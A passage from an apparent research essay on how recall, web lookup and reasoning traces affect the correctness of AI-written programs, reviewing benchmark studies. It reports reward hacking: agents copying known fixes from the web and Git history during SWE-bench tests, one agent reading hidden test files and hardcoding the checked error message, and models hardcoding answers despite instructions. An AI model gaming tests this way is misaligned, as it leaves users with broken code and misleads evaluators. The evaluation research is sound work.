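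GPT-5.4 mini's results show how much the choice of puzzles affects the measured accuracy of a model's programs. Under prompt 1 it wrote 128 programs that the analyser classed as computation, and 116 of them (90.6%) gave the right answer. All 128 were for problems numbered 200 or lower, and half were for problems numbered about 70 or lower. Under prompt 2 the analyser found 577 such programs, and only 81 (14.0%) gave the right answer. The model got the same total number of right answers under both prompts. The accuracy of its programs fell under prompt 2 because it also tried the hard puzzles.

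This selection also helps explain why, across the eight conditions, the share of methods that attempted a computation had a correlation of −0.91 with the accuracy of those attempts. Adikari and Herath warn against concluding that obeying the instruction to compute made models worse at computing, because the attempted puzzles differed between conditions. Leaving out GPT-5.4 mini under prompt 1 weakens the correlation to −0.78. I would not put much weight on that figure either, because only seven conditions remain and four of them use the same model.

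### Does popularity matter once difficulty is held fixed?

In an earlier study, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues tried to separate popularity from difficulty. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021, on problems from before and after that date. The problems came from Project Euler and Codeforces, a programming contest site. The researchers measured a problem's popularity by counting how often its name or number appeared in GitHub repositories about the site it came from. They then estimated how the models' success depended on this count and on the site's own difficulty rating.

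Among problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4 was more likely to solve the more popular ones, even at the same difficulty rating. Each unit increase in the logarithm of the count raised its odds of success by 47.8% on Project Euler and 4.5% on Codeforces. With a one-unit increase, a 50% chance of success would rise to about 60% on Project Euler and 51% on Codeforces.

For Codeforces problems published after the cutoff, GPT-4's success no longer depended on popularity. This is evidence against a pure common cause, because if popular problems were just easier in ways that the ratings miss, popularity should have predicted success after the cutoff too. The same comparison is impossible on Project Euler because the models got all 73 of the later puzzles wrong.

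But Roberts and colleagues tested different abilities on the two sites. On Project Euler, they asked only for the final answer. On Codeforces, they asked for a program and ran it on the site's test cases, sometimes more than 500 for one problem. This shows that exposure helps a model give answers on Project Euler and write working code on Codeforces. The results don't show whether a model that knows a problem's answer can also write a program to solve it, because the researchers didn't test any problem both ways. The effect was much larger on Project Euler, perhaps because a number is easier to memorise than a program, but the sites differ in too many other ways to be sure.

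Popularity also seems to matter more than publication. *Numerical answers to all Project Euler problems* (lucky-bai, 2017) is a public list of answers, without programs, that extends far beyond the first few hundred problems. *project euler* (Santilli) records where the answers to many of the newest problems first leaked, usually on that list. Yet Adikari and Herath found only one matching constant from problem 401 on. A single list was apparently not enough for these models to memorize the answers, or at least to use what they had memorized.

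### When recall replaces computation

On hard problems, recall can go with worse programs, because a model may fall back on remembered values when it can't compute them. O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks*, using the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue that lists the first terms of each sequence. A model had to write a Python program that reads n and prints the nth term, and the grader compared the program's output with the listed terms.

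The prompt banned lookup tables, which are stored lists of the expected outputs. A program that used one scored zero even if every output was right.

The researchers enforced the ban by having another model, GPT-4o, read each program. At first it agreed with a human judge, one of the researchers, on 86% of programs. After they gave it six examples with the human's verdicts, agreement rose to 95% on a new set. They note that the verdict is partly subjective, since programs often contain some legitimate constants.

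The benchmark has 1,000 OEIS sequences, with 250 easy and 250 hard ones from the earliest entries and the same numbers from recent entries. On the recent hard sequences, the detector flagged 12% of the programs from OpenAI's o3, 22% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none from GPT-5, all models from 2025. On the recent easy sequences, the rates were 2.4%, 3.2% and zero. The detector disagreed with the human judge 5% of the time, so the flags on the easy sequences may be mostly errors, but the 12% and 22% rates are harder to explain as errors.

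Avoiding lookup tables did not make the programs correct. With four seconds to run, GPT-5's programs got every tested term right on 4.4% of the recent hard sequences. GPT-5 Pro also had no flagged programs, and its programs got every tested term right on one of the 250 sequences.

The older sequences are better known. Among the 21 models tested on both sets before GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, 19 had more flagged programs on the old hard sequences than on the recent hard ones. The rate for o3-mini was 8.4% on the recent hard sequences and 20.8% on the old ones, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 22.0% and 47.2%. But on the easy sequences, 18 of the 21 models had fewer flagged programs on the old ones.

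Lookup tables were less common for well-known sequences when the problems were easy, but more common when they were hard. A model probably computes a familiar sequence if it can and uses memorized terms if it can't. The old hard sequences may also be harder than the recent ones. They include Ramsey numbers, and mathematicians have needed huge computer searches to narrow some of those down. A test that mixes easy and hard problems could therefore show a positive link, a negative link or no link between recall and correct programs, depending on how many hard problems it includes.

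### The experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would be to ask a model for a puzzle's answer without tools, then run the program it writes for that puzzle on fresh inputs. No published study appears to have done both. The closest evidence comes from two hobbyists who tried early versions of ChatGPT on Project Euler.

mccaffary, in *GPT-4 & ChatGPT*, asked for Python scripts for the first 30 puzzles, then changed details of the puzzles and asked again. In a number of cases, ChatGPT's script gave the right answer to the changed puzzle, but the number that ChatGPT stated next to it was the answer to the original. The model had recalled one answer and written a program that computed another. In other cases it ignored the change and solved the original puzzle.

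terror, in *ChatGPT vs Project Euler*, asked for the answer first and an explanation afterwards. For the first puzzle, ChatGPT correctly answered 233168, but its explanation counted 334 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5 below 1000, one too many in each case. It then made several arithmetic mistakes, subtracted 1000 for a reason that makes no sense, and still arrived at 233168. Without the arithmetic mistakes, the same steps give 233169. A program that followed them would have been wrong, even though the model knew the answer.

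These examples show that a known answer can accompany either a working program or a wrong method. They don't show how often each happens. Measuring that would require counting correct and incorrect programs, both when the answer is known and when it isn't.

| | Program correct on fresh inputs | Program wrong on some fresh input |
|---|---|---|
| **Model gives the published answer** | it knows the answer and can compute it | it knows the answer but can't compute it |
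| **Model does not give it** | it can compute the answer but hasn't memorised it | it can do neither |

To fill in the table, researchers would first ask the model for the answer with little or no room for reasoning, so that it could not work the answer out. They would ask several times, since a model may recall a number only on some attempts. They would then ask for a program in a separate session, so that the answer could not carry over into the code. The program would take the puzzle's limit as an input, so for the first puzzle it would compute f(n) for any n. A trusted program would supply the correct outputs. Some of the material already exists on HackerRank, a coding practice site. Santilli points to its version of the puzzles, which runs programs on several inputs and in 2025 covered problems up to number 254.

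Researchers would then compare how often the program is correct in the two rows, when the model recalls the answer and when it does not. They would have to compare puzzles of similar difficulty, because difficulty, as the common cause, would otherwise produce a gap by itself, as in the invented example. Even at equal difficulty, a gap could arise because training data that includes the answer often includes a solution too.

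Researchers could separate those two explanations by training a copy of a model on the answers alone to a randomly chosen half of a set of unfamiliar puzzles. The two halves would be about equally difficult and well known, and the model would have seen no solutions to either. If the copy then wrote correct programs equally often for both halves, knowing the answers would have made no difference to its programs.

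## Is code that a model remembers or looks up correct?

Unlike a remembered number, remembered code can work for every input, as program A does. A grader that accepts such a program is correct, even if the model remembered it or copied it from a website.

People make an error when they later take the score as a measure of how the model would do on new problems. A model that solves 90 of 100 published problems by recalling their solutions has written 90 correct programs, but it might solve few problems whose solutions are unpublished. A model may also recall a solution incorrectly, by remembering only part of it or changing a detail.

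### Writing known algorithms from memory

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, tested how well 15 models can write famous algorithms from memory. The 77 algorithms, which include merge sort and Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, are so common in public code that the models' training data almost certainly contained them. Each prompt named the algorithm, the programming language and the form of the input, but gave no example code. Combining the algorithms with seven languages and up to four ways of describing a network produced 599 tasks.

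Pass rates ranged from 12.9% for two of the models to 88.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The average for all 15 models was 45.5%. The paper gives it as 41.2%, but its tables show that this is the average for the 13 models with downloadable weights. The models are small or older, so today's leading models would probably do better.

The researchers sorted the failures into four categories: code that did not compile or parse, code that crashed, code that ran for more than 30 seconds, and code that ran normally but printed the wrong output. Wrong output was the main failure in Python and JavaScript, and the stronger models had almost no other kind. It is the hardest kind to notice, because a user has to know the right output to see that anything is wrong. Pass rates for the same algorithm also dropped by more than ten percentage points when the prompt gave a network as a table of connections instead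 of a list.

Even these pass rates probably overstate how many programs were correct, since each program ran on only one input, which was included in the prompt. One task is to implement the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which pairs up as many members of two groups as possible. The test has four members in each group, and the right answer is 4. A program that just returned the size of the first group would pass.

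We also don't know how much of this was recall. In a separate test, Maveli and colleagues described six algorithms from outside the benchmark to gpt-oss-20B, sometimes with the right name, sometimes with a wrong or invented one, and sometimes with none. As long as the description was correct, 85% to 92% of the model's programs were right. When they changed one rule in the description but kept the right name, only 13% of the programs still carried out the real algorithm. The model mostly followed the description, even when the name conflicted with it.

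Giving the models existing code didn't help much either. For most of the tasks, the researchers added an implementation from GitHub to the prompt, cutting longer ones to 80 lines. The average pass rate for the 13 downloadable models went from 41.2% to 40.9%. On the 219 tasks that the models had mostly failed, it rose from 12.9% to 16.9%, but retesting the lowest-scoring tasks is likely to produce some rise anyway.

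### Reproducing whole projects

Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised code in *E2E-SWE* by comparing models' programs with the originals. Their benchmark has 186 tasks, each based on a public GitHub project. An agent must build the whole project from a written specification, starting with an empty folder and without internet access. It succeeds only if its program passes every hidden test.

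To measure overlap, the researchers split the code into tokens, such as names, numbers and brackets. They took every run of 12 tokens in the model's code and calculated the share that also appeared in the original project. Three Claude models had by far the most overlap.

| Model | Highest overlap | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Success rate above 50%, compared with other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
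| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | 9.6 points higher |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | 5.3 points higher |

Of the other ten models, Kimi K3 had four tasks above 50%, Claude Sonnet 5 had two, and eight had none. The researchers work at Meta, whose model, Muse Spark 1.3, had the lowest maximum, 11.1%.

High overlap did not guarantee a working project. If the models did as well in these runs as they did on average, about 65% of Fable 5's high-overlap projects, 76% of Opus 5's and 57% of Opus 4.8's passed. The differences from the other tasks could easily be due to chance, since a 9.6-point difference on 25 tasks is only two or three projects.

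One reason is that the measure divides by the amount of code the model wrote, not by the size of the original. A model that reproduced a tenth of a project perfectly and wrote nothing else would have 100% overlap, but its project would fail. A single mistake in an otherwise faithful copy can also cause a test to fail.

### Same behaviour, different text

Programs A and C have almost the same text, but C is wrong for a third of all inputs. A loop that adds the multiples one by one is correct, though its text looks nothing like A's. Text overlap is therefore a poor way to judge whether two programs do the same thing, and checking for it can miss a solution that a model remembers but writes differently.

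Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for such cases by running the code. A model has functionally memorised a function from its training data if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's version behaves like the original.
2. The text of the two versions is not closely similar.
3. A comparable model that did not train on the same data fails to produce an equivalent version.

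The third condition is meant to exclude code that a competent model would write anyway. But the comparison model was usually an earlier version of the same model, so it might have failed just because it was worse at programming.

The researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data of four open models and kept those with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules. They gave each model a function's first line and some of the code before it. A coding agent then devised ten inputs, ran the original and the model's version on each, and compared what they returned, printed and changed. The two versions counted as equivalent if they agreed on at least 80% of the inputs.

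Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. For the largest model, OLMo-3-32B, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the researchers found by running the code. Of the functions it flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original.

Training data often contains many versions of the same logic. The Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in different words had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. A model that has seen many versions of a function can learn what the function does without memorising the text of any one of them.

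This limits what E2E-SWE's overlap figures can show. Renaming a variable changes every run of 12 tokens that contains it, so a model whose code has low overlap with the original may still have remembered how the original worked. Equivalence under the 80% rule doesn't prove correctness. On ten random inputs, program C would have about a 30% chance of agreeing with program A often enough to count as equivalent.

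### Remembered bug fixes

Much of the research on memorised code uses SWE-bench, whose tasks are old bugs with published fixes. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models a bug report and the name of the project, but none of its code, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some reports mention the file. On reports that don't, o3 got 70% for SWE-bench Verified, 50% for mostly newer bugs from the same projects, and 47% for bugs from other popular projects.

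Naming the file doesn't show that a model remembers the fix, because someone who knows Django well can often guess where a bug is, and that knowledge also helps with new bugs. The drop from 70% to 50% within the same projects is better evidence that o3 had seen the benchmark's tasks, although the newer bugs may have been harder to locate.

In another of their tests, the models saw only the lines just before a fix and had to continue the code. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks. A passage can be a single line, so some of these matches may be coincidence.

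These models were from 2024 and 2025. In 2026, OpenAI found that newer models could still reproduce fixes from SWE-bench Verified. It found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model could produce a complete fix word for word. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes tasks on restructuring existing code, found that agents' passing solutions did not copy the original changes. However, the work on functional memorisation shows that a model may still be recalling a solution even when its text differs from the original.

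### Fixes that agents find during the test

An agent with internet access can search for a fix instead of remembering it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor didn't know which attempts had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

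In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's Git history, the record of past changes. The test environment had restored the code to its state before the fix but left the later changes in the history. When Cursor removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

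If 63% of the successes used a retrieved fix, these make up about 55% of all tasks. Had Opus been unable to solve any of them by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32% without internet access. It fell only to 73.0%, so Opus could evidently solve roughly three quarters of them but looked up the fix anyway. Some of the 14-point drop may also come from losing access to documentation and other ordinary help. But blocking the internet doesn't remove fixes that a model remembers from training, so even 73.0% may overestimate how well Opus would do on new bugs.

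Cursor sells its own coding model, Composer 2.5, so it had an interest in showing that a competitor's score was inflated. But it reported a larger drop for Composer, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Other groups have found the same problem. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's AWS AI Labs turned off internet access and tested models on SWE-bench Pro with and without the later Git history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a similar comparison of eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in several programming languages. None of the eight scored higher without the later history.

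| Study | Benchmark | Model | What the researchers closed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | history and internet | 14.1 |
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | history and internet | 20.7 |
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | history and internet | under 1 |
| Gupta and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | history | 6.9 |
| Gupta and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | history | 3.3 |
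| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.7 | history | 8.0 |

The two groups got conflicting results for Opus 4.6, perhaps because they used different prompts and tools. Prompts can make a large difference. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to read the Git history before editing, it scored 66.8%, compared with 49.7% without the later history. Most of the other models in their main comparison changed by about a point or less.

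*GameLogicBench* (2026) found that four of five combinations of model and settings retrieved the original source code when the network was open. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents using both the web and the Git history but does not say how often. These studies confirm that agents retrieve fixes, but none repeated Cursor's count for Opus 4.8, so the 63% figure depends only on Cursor's AI auditor.

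The 87.1% is also Cursor's own measurement. According to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's published score was 69.2%, close to the 68.5% that Gupta and colleagues measured with the internet off, so the audit doesn't show that Anthropic's published score was inflated.

### Programmers look things up too

For someone who needs a bug fixed, a copied fix may be better than a new one because the project's maintainers have already reviewed and used it. When the software company Superconductor tested agents on its own code, it found them copying the original changes. It considered their output solid, but no longer a measure of independent problem-solving.

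Looking up the fix is a fair way to get working code, but it makes the score misleading. A SWE-bench task restores a project to its state before a bug was fixed. An agent can look up the fix only because the bug is old and the fix has since been published. A company with a new bug in its private code has no published fix for the agent to find.

A lookup invalidates a score if the model uses a kind of source that it wouldn't have for the problems on which the score is supposed to predict its performance. It would usually have documentation, a textbook description of Dijkstra's algorithm, and the project's history up to the day of the bug report. It wouldn't have later changes to the project or a web page with the benchmark's solutions.

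Blocking all access can also make a test less realistic. Gupta and colleagues left the internet on for Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks that need it. Jain accepts that broad access can be part of the task when a benchmark measures how well agents use the context around real code. If a benchmark tests whether an agent can find an existing fix and apply it to an older version of a program, finding the fix is the skill being tested.

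Looking up the tests is harder to defend than looking up a fix. In one of Jain's examples, an agent got hold of the hidden test files and hardcoded the error message the tests checked for. A copied fix normally repairs the bug, but code written to match the tests may do nothing except pass them, leaving the user with a program that doesn't work.

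## If a model works out the answer or the method first, is its program right?

A model that doesn't remember an answer or find it online may still work it out before writing any code. Its reasoning trace can contain the answer to one problem (such as 233168) or a method for the general problem (such as the formula in program A). Researchers have studied how both relate to the program the model then writes.

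### What a program takes from the trace

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studies constraint problems, where the goal is to find values that satisfy a list of conditions. Its four datasets involve finding a time for a meeting, planning a day of meetings around a city, solving logic grid puzzles and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to write a program that finds the solution, and most of the prompts told them not to solve the problem themselves in prose.

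The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B because they needed complete traces, and closed models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini return at most a summary. Each dataset had 100 problems. Some programs were in Python and had to carry out the search themselves, while others only stated the conditions and left the search to a solver, a separate piece of software. The tests produced 2,000 traces with their programs.

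The models usually solved the problems in their traces anyway. In 85% of the traces they tried or ruled out possible values, and in 77% they reached a complete answer.

The paper illustrates its definitions with a small seating problem. Ann, Bob and Cy take chairs 1 to 3, Ann has to sit to the left of Bob, and Cy can't have chair 1. Suppose the trace reaches the answer Ann, Bob, Cy. The program can then use that answer in four ways.

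| Class | What the program does | In the seating problem | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | prints the answer from the trace | prints "Ann, Bob, Cy" | 47 |
| Partly fixed | computes an answer, but keeps some decisions from the trace | puts Ann in chair 1 and searches for the rest | 88 |
| Steered | searches in a way that favours the trace's answer | tries Ann, Bob, Cy first | 28 |
| Independent | searches under all the conditions | tries the orders without regard to the trace | 1,628 |

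Of the 1,791 programs that ran and printed something, 163 (9%) inherited at least part of the answer. GPT-OSS wrote all 47 hardcoded programs, 40 of them Python programs for the city meetings. One of these calculates nothing and stores as text an itinerary whose times the model had worked out in its trace: wait at Nob Hill until 10:58, travel for 17 minutes, and meet Robert at the Presidio from 11:15 to 1:15.

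The traces were too long to label by hand, since DeepSeek's averaged more than 26,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, labelled each paragraph of a trace, then compared the program with the trace. A human who had not seen its verdicts agreed with it on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

The evidence for the four program classes is weaker. Gemma's labels matched another model's on 19 of 20 programs, but Gemma's instructions included examples taken from that model's labels. A human who had seen Gemma's evidence agreed with its labels on 38 of 40 other programs. In the remaining two, Gemma had marked an inherited decision where the human found none. The counts for the rarer classes are therefore approximate.

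### When the answer in the trace is right or wrong

Amonkar and colleagues counted an output as right if it met all the problem's conditions. They then grouped the programs by whether the complete answer in the trace was right.

| Class | Right outputs when the trace's answer is right | Right outputs when the trace's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 26 of 26 | 0 of 19 |
| Partly fixed | at least 93% | 1 of 13 |
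| Steered | at least 93% | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | at least 93% | 27 of 84 (32%) |

A correct answer in the trace strongly predicts a correct program output. When the answer is right, at least 93% of the outputs in every class are right, compared with only 30 of 118 (about 25%) when the answer is wrong.

Some of this gap probably comes from differences in difficulty, as with recalled answers. The amount of solving in the trace seems to matter much less. Among attempts at the same problem, an increase of ten percentage points in the share of the trace spent on solving changed accuracy by only 0.7 points (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). Traces with no solving did lead to fewer right outputs, mainly because more of their programs failed to run.

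A right output, however, doesn't show whether the program searched for the answer or just printed it. All 26 hardcoded programs with a right answer passed, as program B does at n = 1000. This may not matter to someone who only wants one itinerary, but the program was meant to do the search reliably, and a hardcoded program adds no check on the model's own reasoning. In 19 hardcoded programs the model's answer was wrong, and the program printed it anyway.

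Even an independent program may be incorrect, since each one ran on only one problem and could contain an error like program C's.

Independent programs can recover from a mistake in the trace because they compute the answer again. Of the 84 in this study, 27 recovered, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the trace, and 20 were wrong in some other way. A model that misreads a condition may make the same mistake in its program, even if it copies nothing from the trace. Amonkar and colleagues note that Gemma may have missed subtler forms of inheritance.

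The 32% recovery rate is also uncertain because, for the city meetings, Gemma sometimes extracted an answer that combined two tentative itineraries. A trace could then count as wrong even though the model had found a valid itinerary, and some programs would appear to recover from errors that the model never made.

### Hiding the values until the program runs

A model can't hardcode an answer without knowing the values that determine it. Amonkar and colleagues tested this by replacing names, days, times, places and durations with placeholders. In a scheduling problem, for example, Person2 might be busy on Day1 from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6. The placeholder numbers are shuffled, so T3 can be earlier than T2. When the program runs, it receives a table of the real values, such as 9:00 for T3, and uses them to compute the answer.

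The researchers tried this with Qwen and GPT-OSS on the two scheduling datasets, in both Python and a solver language. The average number of tokens used for solving fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 5.9, so the rise may be due to chance.

Accuracy rose most where hardcoding had been most common, from 66% to 82% for GPT-OSS on the city meetings in Python. With placeholders, GPT-OSS solved 28 problems it had previously got wrong. In 13 of those, the earlier program had inherited at least part of its answer.

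Warnings in the prompt worked less well. Two versions reduced the share of the trace spent on solving by about a quarter. GPT-OSS's hardcoded programs for the city meetings fell from 40 to 0 with the first warning and to 1 with the second. But its partly fixed programs rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning and fell to 7 with the second. Some programs no longer printed a finished itinerary but still visited people in an order the model had chosen in its trace.

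Placeholders also changed Qwen's reasoning. Its traces became 54% longer on average, and in the longest ones that the researchers read, the added text was about values the program might receive, such as a busy period ending at 24:00. A programmer writing a program for general use has to consider such cases. However, the researchers ran each program on only one set of values, so the experiment rules out hardcoded answers but doesn't show that the programs work for other values. The method also works only when a problem's values can be separated from its structure, so they used it on only two of the four datasets.

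### Working out the method first

A model can also start from a general method instead of an answer. Hadhoud and colleagues gave models an expert's explanation for each of 83 contest problems, and also tested them without that help. In one condition, a model wrote a program from the problem alone. In another, it first wrote its own explanation of how to solve the problem and then turned that into code. The programs had to pass the contests' full test suites.

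| Model | Problem only | With its own written method | With an expert's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |

Writing a method first made no difference on average. GPT-5 solved 57 problems instead of 56. DeepSeek-R1 improved a lot and did slightly better with its own methods than with the expert's. GPT-OSS-120B did worse when it wrote a method first. Hadhoud and colleagues suggest that a flawed explanation can commit a model to a bad plan.

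An expert's method helped much more, so many of the failures came from not finding a good method. But even with the expert's method, the average model failed more than 60% of the problems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher in all three conditions.

An experienced contest programmer checked whether 22 of the models' methods were right. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written them for the 11 problems of one contest, and the programmer did not know which model had written which.

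| Expert's verdict on the method | Program accepted | Program rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong | 0 | 7 |

Of the three rejected programs with a correct method, two were too slow and one crashed. One of the slow programs used the official method but converted numbers to text for every check and ran out of time.

Five of the seven wrong methods would not have solved the problem. For one problem about paths through a network, GPT-5 tracked the values leading to each point but not those leading away from it. The other two would have given right answers, but too slowly for a contest's time limits, so they also count as wrong.

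A right method therefore seems to be a good sign, though not a guarantee. The sample is small and comes from one contest and one expert. None of the seven wrong methods was accepted, but by the earlier calculation, the true acceptance rate for wrong methods could still be as high as 35% at the 95% limit.

In a larger comparison, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, every model's programs also passed more often when Gemini marked the method right. A few programs passed even though Gemini had marked the method wrong, but its verdicts matched the expert's on only 18 of the 22 methods, so some of those methods may have been right.

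These results concern methods a model writes down before coding. How often invalid reasoning leads to a right answer in mathematics and science is a separate question.

### Using predicted outputs to check code

A model can also predict what a program should return, and a grader can compare the prediction with the program's output. This is useful for new problems because it needs no reference answer.

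Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed an influential version of this idea in *CodeT*. They asked a model for many programs and, separately, for many tests, each with an input and an expected output. They ran every program on every test and grouped programs that passed exactly the same tests. A group's score was the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they passed.

Suppose two programs pass the same three tests, while a third passes four tests, only some of which are the same. The pair scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the third scores 1 × 4 = 4, so the method picks a program from the pair. Agreement between programs can outweigh a few extra passed tests, which is useful because some of the generated tests are wrong.

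On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, this raised the share solved by the model code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. The method is still in use. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) compares newer techniques with it, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts it to filter out bad tests.

CodeT assumes that the model produces its programs and tests independently and that wrong programs rarely agree with each other. The second assumption often failed. On 53 of the 164 problems, an older model, code-cushman-001, generated at least one correct program, but CodeT ranked another group of programs higher. Chen and colleagues attributed about 80% of these cases to the model misunderstanding the problem.

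One problem was to sort a list in a direction that depends on the sum of its first and last values. Some programs wrongly added all the values instead. Four of these passed 138 tests, for a score of 552 (4 × 138). Three correct programs passed more tests, 158, but scored 474 (3 × 158). The wrong reading scored higher because more programs shared it.

### Why the checker should not see the code

A model's tests are even less independent if it writes them after seeing a wrong program. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected wrong programs from five models and asked the same models to write tests for those programs. A test counted as detecting an error if it failed on the wrong program and passed on the reference solution.

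The models detected about 25% of the errors when they wrote tests from the task description alone, but about 14% when they wrote them in the same conversation, after the wrong code. The researchers deliberately chose errors that were hard to detect. They excluded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests and kept the least obvious error for each task.

Tests written from the description alone often triggered the error at a lower rate than the other tests, but they detected it more often. The difference therefore probably lies in the expected outputs. A model that has seen the code can choose an input that exposes the error but record the wrong output as the expected one. For program C, such a test might use n = 9 and expect 23 instead of 14. Asking the models to reason step by step about the code did not remove the effect.

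*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with a wrong expected value can pass on the faulty code and run all the relevant lines. Such a test looks good if researchers judge it only by the usual measures, which are whether it passes and how much code it runs.

*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) presents TRAILS, a method meant to reduce this bias. A model reads the task description, lists three kinds of situations the program should handle, and writes inputs for them. TRAILS runs the program on those inputs. The model then sees each input with its output, but not the code, and judges whether the output fits the description. In the setting that worked best overall, TRAILS accepts a program if the model approves at least 80% of its outputs.

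One example is a coin game in which Alice moves first. A program wrongly named Bob as the winner for one input. When the prompt included the code, the model followed the code's logic and accepted the result. When the prompt included only the rules, the input and the output, the model found that Alice should have won.

The researchers compared TRAILS with asking the model whether the code was right. They used contest problems from two datasets, LiveCodeBench with programs written by models and CoCoClaNeL with programs written by people. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses.

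| Judging model | LiveCodeBench, reading the code | LiveCodeBench, TRAILS | CoCoClaNeL, reading the code | CoCoClaNeL, TRAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

TRAILS did better in all six comparisons, but it used 12 to 22 times as many tokens. The verdicts on CoCoClaNeL were still poor. The paper's largest reported improvement, 39%, is a rise from 0.19 to 0.26 at a slightly lower approval threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using results on these datasets, so TRAILS may do somewhat worse on new ones. The judging models are fairly small, and a stronger model might be better at both tasks.

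The 80% rule allows for some mistakes by the judge, but it also lets a program pass with some wrong outputs. Even with a perfect judge, program C would have about a 14% chance of passing on nine random inputs, because the rule allows one wrong output in nine.

TRAILS also misses errors that never reach the judge. If a program crashes on an input, TRAILS tries to repair the input and discards it if the repair fails, because the input itself may be invalid. One program crashed whenever its first number was larger than its second. TRAILS had identified this situation but discarded the inputs that would have exposed the error, then approved the remaining outputs. Another program handled only substrings that began at the start of a text, and few runs produced an input that tested later starting points.

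### When both sides share an error

Agreement between a predicted answer and a program's output is strong evidence only if the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Suppose the program's output is right with probability p, the prediction is right with probability r, and whether one is right does not affect the other. If both are wrong, they match with probability m. Assuming that there is only one right answer, the probability that the output is right when the two agree is

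p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × m).

If p and r are both 0.6 and wrong answers match only 1% of the time, agreement raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.996. In Amonkar and colleagues' study, the answer in the trace and the independent program's output were both wrong in 57 cases and matched in 37 of them (65%). If m is 0.65, agreement raises the probability to only 0.78. If the program copies the prediction, the probability stays at 0.6.

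These figures are only illustrative, because the formula ignores differences in difficulty. In the study, agreement did usually mean a right output, since only 37 (3.6%) of the 1,027 independent programs that printed the same answer as the trace were wrong. But checking for agreement would catch none of those 37, and it would also miss at least 18 of the 19 wrong hardcoded programs.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, warns that an expected output based only on a model's own knowledge can be wrong with no sign of an error. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests first and may revise both the tests and the code when they disagree. The agent can therefore fix a bad test, but it can also reach agreement by changing a good test to fit a wrong program.

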